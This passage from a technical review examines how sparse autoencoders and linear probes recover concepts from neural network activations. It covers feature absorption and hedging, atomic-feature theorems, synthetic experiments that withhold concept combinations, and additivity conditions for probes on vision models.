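The experimenters also tried data in which 75% of the inputs contained only one concept. The penalty then clearly favoured the original axes, at about 0.63 against 0.77. More of the SAEs found the original concepts, but not reliably, so at least some of the failures must have come from training getting stuck rather than from the loss. Adding Till's proposed penalty on latents with similar directions did not help. It had little chance of helping, because the diagonals are also perpendicular to each other.

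### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Real concepts are seldom independent of one another, and researchers have described three ways in which correlated concepts distort an SAE's latents.

Feature splitting is the mildest of these problems. It occurs when a single latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words that start with a small "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". They do not consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the concept.

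Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". If the SAE had separate latents for the two concepts, both would have to be active on "short". The SAE can avoid activating both by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switching the "starts with S" latent off for that word. If the directions are perpendicular, this reduces the sparsity penalty from 2 to √2, as for the red circle. The composite needs no additional latent, because "short" always starts with S and the composite can replace the latent for "short". Absorption therefore avoids the extra width that 100 colour-shape combinations would require.

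Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four latents and four concepts with perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both, and the specific concept's latent included both directions.

They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter S as the main latent was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.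 Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the S direction from that latent.

Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, and it became more common as the number of latents or the sparsity increased. None of the SAEs matched the linear probes at detecting first letters. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity objective, which scores each sample separately and does not keep the code consistent across samples. In the colour example, the loss does not require red circles and red squares to share a latent.

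An absorbed latent can fail on combinations that were in the training data. The "starts with S" latent fails on words common enough to have latents of their own, but it should still work on a rare word that starts with S. A probe or a composite dictionary is instead at risk on combinations missing from its training data.

Feature hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated concepts, happens when the SAE has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent matched the more frequent one. When the second concept occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the first's appearances, the latent also included the second, at about a quarter of the first's strength. When the two tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second.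 Each mixture lowers the average reconstruction error because the presence of one concept is evidence about the other. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent hedging with either kind of correlation.

To look for hedging in language models, the same authors added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose their components along the new latents' directions. This effect shrank as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption.

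Too much sparsity also mixes concepts, even in an SAE with enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) varied L0, the average number of active latents per input, on data built from 50 perpendicular concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated concepts, and the mixtures reconstructed the data better than the true directions did at the same sparsity, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true number, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training that starts there moves away.

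SAEs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, but this would rank a perfect SAE below one with mixed latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. They also found that raising L0 later in training did not fully repair the latents, whereas lowering it from too high a value did.

### The case that parts win in the end

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who proved the bounds on linear probes described earlier, argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that learning combinations is a temporary stage for SAEs. They show that if activations are sums of a few concept directions, a large enough SAE with the right sparsity must find many of those concepts, which they call atoms.

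Their uniqueness theorem concerns exact reconstruction. It assumes that at most K of M concepts are active on any input, and that the concepts' directions are distinct enough that different sparse codes always produce different activations. It also assumes that every set of K concepts occurs together somewhere in the data, with strengths varied enough that the codes do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can reconstruct all the activations with fewer than K active latents. The true dictionary is the only one with M latents that can reconstruct them all with K active, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

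In the colour example, if every strength is fixed at 1, composite latents reconstruct each input with one active latent, even though two concepts are present. If the strengths vary independently, the activations of red circles spread over part of a plane, but a single latent covers only a line in that plane. Composite latents then can't reconstruct the inputs exactly with fewer active latents than the parts need.

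Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word as long as the two always appear together. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk" and would have to use both. The vocabulary would then be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a tree on its own would take two words instead of one.

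A real SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts and reconstructs only approximately. The authors' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which concept i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all concepts except the m most frequent. A dictionary with m latents and K active at once, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every concept for which

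pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries therefore recover more of the frequent concepts and keep those that smaller ones had found.

The proof works by intersecting subspaces. If a dictionary reconstructs red circles well at all strengths, some of its latents must span nearly the same plane as "red" and "circle". The same holds for red squares and the plane of "red" and "square". These two planes share only the line along "red", so one latent must lie close to that line.

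The numerical guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees only that an SAE with m latents recovers on the order of √m concepts. In the paper's simulations with known concepts, SAEs recovered a much larger share than this.

A third theorem covers concepts that imply others. It applies to families of one parent and two children, in which every input with the parent also has exactly one of the children. If a family is frequent enough, a large enough dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, each active on nearly the same inputs as its concept. This conflicts with the idea that absorption only gets worse as the dictionary grows.

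To explain why researchers nevertheless see splitting and absorption, Peng and colleagues describe mixed latents as molecules. Take the concepts "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is one or the other:

- With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog". It is active for every pet.
- With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". No latent is active for every pet, so the general concept seems to have disappeared.
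- With three latents, the SAE can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and the general concept returns.

Widening the SAE is not enough to move it from two latents to three. If all strengths are fixed at 1, the two mixed latents already reconstruct both animals exactly, with one active latent each. A third latent would not reduce the error, and using it would make the code less sparse. A third latent helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately and the sparsity rule lets both latents be active. The paper agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that overly tight sparsity limits are a second cause of splitting.

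### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that SAEs that differ in size or training data should share many latents. Peng and colleagues tested this using about 90 million texts and two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their TopK SAEs ranged from 512 latents with k = 32 to 131,072 latents with k = 128. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

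In the SAE with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions had a match in every larger SAE for one model and 69.4% for the other. Matching latents by their activity on the texts gave 59.7% and 66.4%. The rising k alone did not explain the result, since 58.7% and 63.6% of the smaller SAE's directions still had a match in every larger SAE when its k was set to 128. Persistence was lower among the rarer concepts of larger SAEs. At 32,768 latents, under half of the directions persisted, and only 54.5% had a match in a second SAE of the same size trained from a different random start.

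The test of the second prediction used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five different mixtures of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across any two mixtures. For comparison, directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, usually about 1%. Similarity between the texts alone therefore does not explain the overlap between SAEs.

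The third test used labelled hierarchies: the first one or two letters of a word, the continent and country of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each label, the best single latent was chosen on one half of the data and scored on the other. Average scores at every level of all three hierarchies were highest for autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

Words starting with "a" show the predicted disappearance and return. In the SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the figure fell to 24%, and a separate latent covered "ab". At 131,072, it was back at 95%, and the SAE also had latents for the two-letter beginnings. But the dip vanished when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Tight sparsity therefore seems to have caused most of the splitting, and width much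 less.

These results are the best evidence so far that splitting need not go on indefinitely. They do not directly contradict the rise in absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured, because the SAEs in that study had at most about 65,000 latents, worked on single words inside a language model, and mostly had a lower L0. Peng and colleagues leave tests on a language model's internal activations to future work.

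### When combinations are missing

The uniqueness theorem requires every set of K concepts to occur together, so it does not apply if even one combination is missing. It therefore does not apply to the coloured shapes, since no single object is both red and blue.

The recovery principle has a much weaker requirement: for any two concepts, each must occur without the other with a probability above some fixed minimum. In a ten-by-ten grid without blue squares, "blue" still occurs with nine other shapes and "square" with nine other colours, so the condition holds. If the concepts' strengths also vary enough, the theorem gives reason to expect separate latents for "blue" and "square" even though the two never occurred together in training.

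In the two-by-two grid, leaving out the blue square breaks the condition. Blue then occurs only on circles, so the plane of "blue" and "circle" is the only one containing the blue line, and no second plane intersects it there. An SAE might still find "blue" if the strength of blue varies independently of the circle's, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. With fixed strengths, a latent for "blue circle" fits the data just as well. The smallest test designs described earlier, which change one value at a time from an anchor combination, have the same defect for every value that differs from the anchor.

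The theorem for hierarchies does allow one concept always to accompany another, but its guarantee is too weak for new combinations. It covers the inputs on which a latent is active and leaves its direction partly open. Suppose blue always comes with circle, at strengths y and x. Then for any positive number t,

xc + yb = (x + ty)c + y(b − tc).

The right-hand side is an equally exact code with the same two latents active, but the "blue" latent now has the direction b − tc, which includes a negative amount of "circle". This works as long as every blue object is a circle. To reconstruct a blue square, the SAE would have to activate "circle" on an object that is not one. This problem can arise for concepts that occurred together only by accident in the training data, but it cannot arise for "cat" and "pet", because "cat" never occurs without its parent concept.

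Other assumptions are also doubtful in practice. The recovery principle requires strengths that vary smoothly, but a property such as "starts with S" may be either present or absent. The principle allows the code to be any function of the input, whereas an SAE has to compute it with a fixed encoder. Its guarantee about when latents are active covers only inputs like those in training. It also compares only dictionaries whose directions are far from redundant. This excludes a dictionary with "red", "circle" and "red circle" together, because the third direction is a sum of the other two. A real SAE can learn all three, and if it is trained with an L1 penalty, doing so would reduce that penalty.

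### Whether a stable latent is a part

If the theory is right, atoms are stable, but stable latents are not necessarily atoms. In the two-dimensional experiment, most of the SAEs learned the diagonals. Similarly, a combination that is common in every corpus could get a latent in every SAE, whatever the SAE's size or training data.

A composite latent in a small SAE could also count as persistent just because the larger SAEs contain one of its parts. A latent for "red circle" with the direction (r + c)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with "red", which is just above the 0.7 that Peng and colleagues required for a match. Comparing latents by activity is safer, because in a ten-by-ten grid with all combinations equally common, "red circle" and "red" have a correlation of only about 0.3, well below the same threshold. Roughly 60% to 66% of the latents still persist on that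 comparison, so composites of this kind cannot account for most of the result.

The labelled hierarchies are better evidence that latents match real concepts, because the labels do not come from an SAE. But they test nested concepts, such as countries within continents, rather than attributes that can combine freely, such as colour and shape. The training and test examples also come from the same kinds of words, cities and species. None of the tests holds out a combination, so even a latent that persists at every size may fail to activate when its concept appears in a new combination.

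## Experiments on synthetic data with known concepts

Testing a readout on unseen combinations requires knowing which concepts are active and controlling which of them occur together. Synthetic activations make both possible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from up to 10,000 known concepts and withheld some of the combinations. They then compared linear probes and SAEs with older methods that search for a sparse code separately for each activation. Given the true concept directions, such a search was almost perfect on the withheld combinations. When it had to learn the directions from data, it did better than the probe with up to about 500 concepts but worse with many more. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any scale.

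### How the researchers built the data

Each data set has m concepts, with m ranging from 50 to 10,000. In the main runs, every activation contains k = 10 of them, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The concept directions come from a random matrix, so none is privileged. The number of dimensions is set by a compressed-sensing formula, 2k ln(m/k), which gives 47 dimensions for 100 concepts and about 139 for 10,000. The layer therefore always has fewer dimensions than concepts, which puts it in superposition, but a nonlinear method that knows the directions should be able to recover the strengths.

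The task is to decide whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5. In training, concept 1 appears only with other concepts from the first half of the list, while examples without it use concepts from the whole list. In the test, concept 1 is always active and appears only with concepts from the second half. Half of the test examples are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

This split is particularly hard for a linear probe. As in the smaller examples, the probe can lower its training error by responding negatively to concepts that never appear with concept 1 in training. In the test, nine such concepts are active at once, and their negative effects add up.

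The same paper derives the probe's exact accuracy on the withheld pair for three concepts in two dimensions, and simulations matched it. The direction of concept 1 is twice as long as the other two. With the directions 120 degrees apart, the accuracy is 75%, compared with 62.5% in the earlier example, where all the directions had equal length. With concept 1 at 100 degrees from each of the others, the accuracy is about 91%. The error shrinks as the other two directions get closer to being opposite, because a single boundary then suits both pairs.

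### Searching for a code for each activation

The main alternative to an encoder in these experiments is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It looks for the code ẑ that minimises

½‖h − Aẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁,

where h is the activation and the columns of A are the concept directions. This is almost the loss of a basic SAE, but FISTA minimises it separately for each activation. It starts from a code of zeros and repeats three steps:

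1. Compute the residual h − Aẑ, which is the part of the activation that the current code does not explain.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every concept direction, and add a fixed fraction of the results to the code.
3. Move every strength towards zero by a small amount proportional to λ, and stop at zero any strength that would cross it.

FISTA also has momentum: each round starts a little beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last change, which speeds up convergence.

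In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, suppose a withheld pair has true strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6), a clear positive that the linear probe missed. The dot products of the activation with the three directions are 0.6, −0.75 and 0.15. With a fraction of 2/3, a very small λ, no momentum and a rule that strengths cannot be negative, the first round gives (0.4, 0, 0.1), the second about (0.57, 0, 0.27) and the third about (0.68, 0, 0.38). Further rounds bring the code closer to (0.9, 0, 0.6). A larger λ makes the final strengths slightly too small; λ = 0.01, for example, gives (0.88, 0, 0.58). The calculation uses only the activation and the directions, so it doesn't matter whether concepts 1 and 3 have occurred together before.

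The rule against negative strengths matters in such a small layer because the code (0.3, −0.6, 0) produces the same activation with a smaller total strength. FISTA would return that code if negative values were allowed.

Nobody has the true directions for a real network, so a practical method also has to learn them. Classical dictionary learning alternates between using FISTA to compute codes for the training activations with the current dictionary and updating the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested FISTA with the true dictionary, as an upper bound, and with a dictionary learned this way (called learned sparse coding below). They also tested ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit SAEs. Their linear probe was a regression from the activation to the true strengths of all the concepts, so unlike the other methods it used labels.

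### What the scores measure

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average correlation between each concept's true strength and the activity of the latent matched to it. Latents are matched to concepts one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. A score of 1 means that the code contains every concept, possibly in a different order or on a different scale.

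Accuracy measures only how often a logistic classifier correctly predicts whether concept 1 is above 0.5 in the withheld combinations. The classifier is trained on each method's codes for familiar combinations and can use any number of latents.

Two further scores help show whether a failure comes from the dictionary or the encoder. The cosine between each learned direction and its matched true direction measures the quality of the dictionary independently of the encoder. Support precision is the share of active latents whose matched concepts are present. If the cosines are high but the precision is low, the dictionary is good and the encoder selects the wrong latents.

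### Results on the withheld combinations

With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 97% on withheld combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Its correlation was also near-perfect, although the paper gives the minimum as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. The activations therefore contain enough information to answer the question. In separate runs with 50 to 200 concepts, FISTA's correlation rose sharply once the layer had roughly the number of dimensions given by the formula. Learned sparse coding needed somewhat more dimensions for the same rise.

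With up to 500 concepts, learned sparse coding also did well on the withheld combinations, with an accuracy of 92% against 83% for the probe. With several thousand concepts, the probe did better. At 10,000, the correlation for learned sparse coding had fallen to about 0.3. It was about as low on familiar combinations, so the method had failed to learn the concepts themselves. Increasing the number of active concepts had a similar effect. With 1,000 concepts, learned sparse coding beat the probe when up to 10 were active, but its accuracy fell sharply when many more were.

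On familiar combinations, the SAEs' correlations levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even in layers with more than enough dimensions for FISTA. The SAEs did worse on withheld combinations, but most of their latents did not track individual concepts even on familiar ones. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about composition than the paper's title suggests. A fairer test would start with an SAE that had recovered the concepts on familiar inputs.

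With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 samples to 100,000 did not help the SAEs. The correlation for learned sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 by 1,000 samples, and its accuracy on withheld combinations reached 88%, compared with 68% for the probe. The TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at correlations of around 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. All three SAEs had lower accuracy than the probe.

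### How a probe can be accurate and still have a low correlation

With 10,000 concepts, the probe's mean correlation was only 0.07, but its output for concept 1 separated positives from negatives on withheld combinations with an AUC of about 0.93. Both can hold because the correlation is averaged over all 10,000 concepts, while the AUC is for concept 1 alone. If the probe read concept 1 perfectly and every other concept with a correlation of 0.07, the mean would still be 0.07.

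The mean correlation is bound to be low in such a narrow layer. If the concepts' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the squared correlations between the m concepts and their best linear readouts add up to at most d, the number of dimensions. The mean correlation is therefore at most √(d/m), however much training data is used. This limit is about 0.69 for 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, but only about 0.12 for 10,000 concepts in 139 dimensions.

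Concept 1 on its own is much easier to read. Two random directions in 139 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√139, or 0.085, so nine partners with strengths between 0 and 1 typically add interference of about 0.15, which leaves most examples on the correct side of 0.5. In 47 dimensions, the interference is about 0.25. The withheld combinations are harder than this because the probe has learned to respond negatively to the partners, but a wider layer still helps. Reading one chosen concept therefore becomes easier as the experiment grows, because the layer gets wider while the number of active concepts stays at 10. Learning all the directions becomes harder, which helps explain why the probe overtakes learned sparse coding.

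Concept 1 is also overrepresented in the training data. If half of the 5,000 training samples contain it, it occurs 2,500 times, while an average concept among the 10,000 occurs about five times. A probe's accuracy on one well-represented label is therefore weak evidence of whether linear readouts could recover the layer's other concepts.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

An SAE can fail because its encoder produces the wrong code or because its dictionary has the wrong directions. The first error is called the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the code a fixed encoder produces for an activation and the best sparse code available for it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

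O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard SAE encoder cannot recover the exact strengths of concepts in superposition if at least two concepts can be active at once. Clean probes for three concepts in a plane are impossible for the same reason. Recovering exact strengths for m concepts requires m independent sets of weights, and a layer with fewer than m dimensions cannot have that many.

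The theorem rules out exact codes, but the error could still be small. Each latent of a ReLU SAE is essentially a linear probe with a threshold, so Garg and colleagues' bounds apply to its interference.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, optimising each code separately gave the highest correlation, and an encoder with a hidden layer beat the standard one by nearly 10%. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE, but optimising the codes on the SAE's dictionary made little difference. O'Neill and colleagues present their results as evidence about the encoder, but this comparison already suggested that the SAE's dictionary was also a problem.

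They also tried richer encoders on activations from the language model GPT-2. When the encoder had a hidden layer, descriptions of its latents predicted the latents' activity with a median F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the standard SAE. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which they attribute to poor training. None of these experiments withheld combinations of concepts.

Matching pursuit is a compromise between a fixed encoder and a full search. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. For the strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6) in the three-concept example, it picks concept 1 with strength 0.6, then concept 3 with strength 0.45. After two steps, it has found the right concepts but underestimated both strengths. FISTA gets closer because it keeps adjusting all the strengths together.

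Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. They report that it recovered hierarchical and nonlinear features that standard SAEs missed. The method suits concepts that refine one another step by step, since each new latent only has to explain what the previous ones left over. They also warn that it may suit flat or entangled concepts less well, and that choosing greedily at each step may not produce the best overall code.

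A more flexible encoder does not necessarily help with new combinations. In the case with three concepts and two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. This closed the amortisation gap on the training data, and the SAE recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly. But the gap remained on new data, and the SAE assigned every example of the withheld pair to concepts that had occurred together in training.

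To separate the two possible causes, they next kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. The codes should have improved greatly if the encoder were the main problem, but in most cases they barely did. Correlations stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, while learned sparse coding reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller scales. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of zero led to the same result. The penalty strength λ explained only part of the difference. With 5,000 concepts, the best λ raised the correlation from about 0.25 to about 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

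The directions themselves were poor, and rescaling them did not help. With 5,000 concepts, their cosines with the true directions were only about 0.2 to 0.35, which is roughly what chance would give. That layer has about 125 dimensions, where 5,000 random directions would also have an average cosine of about 0.3 after matching, because each true direction has so many candidates. Learned sparse coding scored about 0.25 at this scale, so it too had learned almost nothing about the directions.

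TopK with 100 concepts was the exception. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. The TopK encoder's own codes had levelled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in the runs with more data, and only about half of its active latents were correct, so the encoder was the main problem here. Replacing an encoder can reveal its errors only if the dictionary is good, because no method of choosing among wrong directions will recover the concepts. The poor results for the other SAEs therefore do not show that their encoders were adequate.

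Dictionary learning also converged faster when it started from a good SAE dictionary. Starting from the TopK dictionary, learned sparse coding reached a correlation of 0.94 within five rounds of updates. From a random dictionary, it started at a correlation of 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

### Two versions of the diagnosis

The published and revised versions of this work give opposite explanations for the SAEs' failure. In the abstract published at the UAI conference in August 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues wrote that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and reported that searching for each code separately substantially improved results on withheld combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the preprint as revised in October 2026, they instead identified dictionary learning as the main obstacle and wrote that replacing the encoder does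 not close the gap. The page accompanying their code, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (2026), also attributes the failure to dictionaries that point in the wrong directions.

The revised preprint is not entirely consistent. Its main text reports that replacing the encoder gives no consistent gain in accuracy, while an appendix says that the replacement consistently improves on the original SAEs. The preprint also says that TopK's advantage in finding directions disappears at scale, but one caption says that TopK's cosines stay above 0.9 throughout. These inconsistencies affect the explanation for the SAEs' failure but not the broad comparison with FISTA on the true dictionary. The evidence supports a more limited conclusion than either abstract, namely that the main obstacle was the dictionary for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs and the encoder for TopK with 100 concepts.

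### Too few samples and too many active latents

The runs with thousands of concepts may have failed for lack of data. According to the captions for these runs, they all used 5,000 training samples, regardless of the number of concepts. The researchers varied the amount of data only for 100 concepts. With 10 concepts active per sample, each concept occurs 500 times on average when there are 100 concepts, but only 10 times when there are 5,000.

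Learned sparse coding did poorly with so few occurrences even in the small layer. With 100 concepts and 100 samples, each concept also occurs about 10 times, and the correlation was only about 0.5. With 1,000 samples, each concept occurs about 100 times, and the correlation rose to 0.98. Each concept also occurs about 100 times in the 500-concept run, where the method still beat the probe. The method's decline between 500 and 10,000 concepts could therefore come from the shortage of samples, the number of concepts or both.

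With 5,000 concepts, a wrong dictionary can score better in training than the correct one. A dictionary with 5,000 latents can store one training activation in each latent. It then reconstructs every training activation exactly with one active latent, where the true dictionary needs ten, and its L1 penalty is lower, as it was for the "red circle" latent. Such a dictionary would be useless on new data, but neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty would reveal this during training. With 10,000 concepts the problem is worse, because the training set contains about 695,000 numbers and the dictionary has twice as many parameters.

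A run with 10,000 concepts and a million samples would give each concept 1,000 occurrences and show how much of the failure is due to scale. It would also take a lot of compute. Learned sparse coding took about as long as the SAEs with up to 1,000 latents, but it took up to 6,000 seconds in the largest runs.

The ReLU SAE's poor results with 100 concepts hardly changed between 100 and 100,000 samples, so a shortage of data cannot explain them. A more likely cause is that the SAE was not sparse. About 90% of its latents were active on a typical input, although only 10 of the 100 concepts were. With 5,000 concepts, about 120 latents were active in a layer of about 125 dimensions. That is nearly enough to reconstruct any activation from almost any set of directions, so training for reconstruction did little to steer the SAE toward the concepts' true directions. JumpReLU had the same problem,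 with about 300 active latents.

The SAEs' sparsity penalty was 0.0001, a thousandth of the value used for FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues noticed the mismatch and varied the penalty in FISTA, but the SAEs had already learned their dictionaries with the weaker one. A stronger penalty during training might have led to better directions. The good TopK dictionary with 100 concepts fits this explanation, because the TopK rule directly limits the number of active latents. The experiment shows that these SAEs failed, but it is weaker evidence that ReLU SAEs must fail on this kind of data.

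### Tests on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using eight text classification tasks from a standard SAE benchmark. They reported average accuracies of 95.79% for sparse coding, 94.63% for the SAE and 95.62% for the linear probe. Sparse coding beat the probe by 0.17 percentage points. With 1,000 test examples per task, the sampling error of each average is about 0.24 points, so the two methods performed about equally well.

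These tests did not withhold any combinations, so a classifier could do well on them by using whatever usually accompanies a topic. The synthetic split was designed to expose this kind of shortcut. For Pythia, the researchers also trained on only 50,000 tokens, compared with the billions used for large SAEs. The results show that sparse coding can match a probe on ordinary classification, but they do not show that its large advantage on new combinations in synthetic data carries over to language models.

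Another study withheld an entire class from an SAE trained on real activations. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and test whether one latent, or several active together, picks out the same set. Their synthetic concepts are clusters of points in two dimensions. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent of a ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. Each latent excluded some of the neighbours, and only their overlap matched the cluster. These figures come from the best of ten training runs.

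The same paper then trained SAEs on image embeddings from the vision model DINOv3, using a ten-class data set with all pictures of one class, the tench (a fish), left out. It used labelled pictures of tench to choose latents, and counted a picture as a tench if all the chosen latents were active. A single TopK latent identified tench with an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included them, while the best group of latents reached 0.80 when it did not. For ReLU SAEs, leaving out tench lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.74, because the chosen latents found only 61% of the tench, though they gave few false positives.

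Latents learned from the other nine classes were thus partly reusable for a class absent from the SAE's training data. Such reuse would be much harder in the data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, because a random direction has little in common with the directions of the other concepts. Real embeddings have more shared structure, so results from random directions may understate what combinations of an SAE's latents can reveal.

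The tench result concerns decoding with the help of labels, which is the weakest sense of recovery. No single latent had to represent the missing class, and the researchers did not withhold a combination of concepts that the SAE had already learned separately. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate, and a linear classifier on the original embeddings made almost no errors on it. The SAE's latents therefore lost information that a probe could read, even in this favourable case.

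## Vision models tested on unseen combinations

Image data sets can contain every combination of properties such as shape, colour and position, so researchers can withhold chosen combinations as they do with synthetic activations, but using a real network. A linear probe's accuracy on the withheld images depends largely on how close the activations are to a sum of one vector per property. Activations in large pretrained vision models are partly additive in this sense, and probes on them classify many unseen combinations correctly, but far from all.

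### What perfect transfer requires

Uselis and colleagues suppose that linear readouts fitted to a few combinations work on all of them, and ask what the activations must then look like. They state three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some possible activation makes the readout give that combination as its answer.
- Transferability: a readout fitted to any permitted training set classifies every combination correctly.
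- Stability: readouts fitted to different permitted training sets give every input the same probabilities.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone requires a layer with at least k dimensions for k concepts, no matter how many values each concept has.

Their theorem covers k concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on a logistic loss, which tends towards the widest margin. The permitted training sets are either all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, or all those with an anchor and one further example per concept. If the three requirements hold, every activation is a sum of one vector for each concept, set by that concept's value. The difference between the vectors for a concept's two values, such as red minus blue, is also perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept. Conversely, activations with this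 structure are enough for readouts to generalise in this way.

With one colour concept and one shape concept, both rules allow training on any three of the four objects, and by the theorem the four activations form a rectangle. If the researcher withholds the red triangle, the red circle is the only red object in the training set, so it lies exactly on the edge of the margin and gets a colour score of +1. If the researcher withholds the red circle instead, the red triangle gets +1. Stability makes these two readouts identical, so a single colour readout gives +1 to both red objects and, for the same reason, −1 to both blue ones. The shape readout likewise gives +1 to both triangles and −1 to both circles.

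The widest-margin weights point to the lone red circle from the nearest point on the line between the two blue objects. That point is some fraction λ of the way from the blue circle to the blue triangle. In the training set where the blue circle is the lone blue object, the nearest point on the red side is a fraction γ of the way from the red circle to the red triangle. The readout is the same in both cases, so the step across the margin is too, which gives

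λ(blue triangle − blue circle) + γ(red triangle − red circle) = 0.

Each bracket raises the shape score by 2, so 2λ + 2γ = 0. Neither λ nor γ can be negative, so both are zero. The step from the blue circle to the red circle then depends only on the colour readout's weights. The step from the blue triangle to the red triangle must be the same, so the figure is a parallelogram. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so adjacent sides are perpendicular and the figure is a rectangle.

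### How much depends on stability

Stability is a very strong requirement because the probabilities must be equal, not just the answers. For example, a blue circle at (0, 0), a red circle at (2, 0), a blue triangle at (0.5, 2) and a red triangle at (2.5, 2) form a slightly slanted parallelogram. For both colour and shape, a readout fitted to any three of these objects classifies the fourth correctly. But the red circle's colour score is 1 if the researcher withholds the red triangle and 0.5 if the researcher withholds the red circle. Its probability of being red falls from 73% to 62%, so stability fails even though every answer is right.

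A greater slant does cause errors. With the triangles at (1.5, 2) and (3.5, 2), the colour readout fitted without the red circle puts its boundary at 2.5 on the horizontal axis and classifies the red circle as blue. The activations are still an exact sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, so additivity alone does not guarantee transfer. Exact additivity isn't necessary either, because if one corner of the rectangle moves slightly, the four activations are no longer an exact sum, but every readout still classifies the withheld object correctly.

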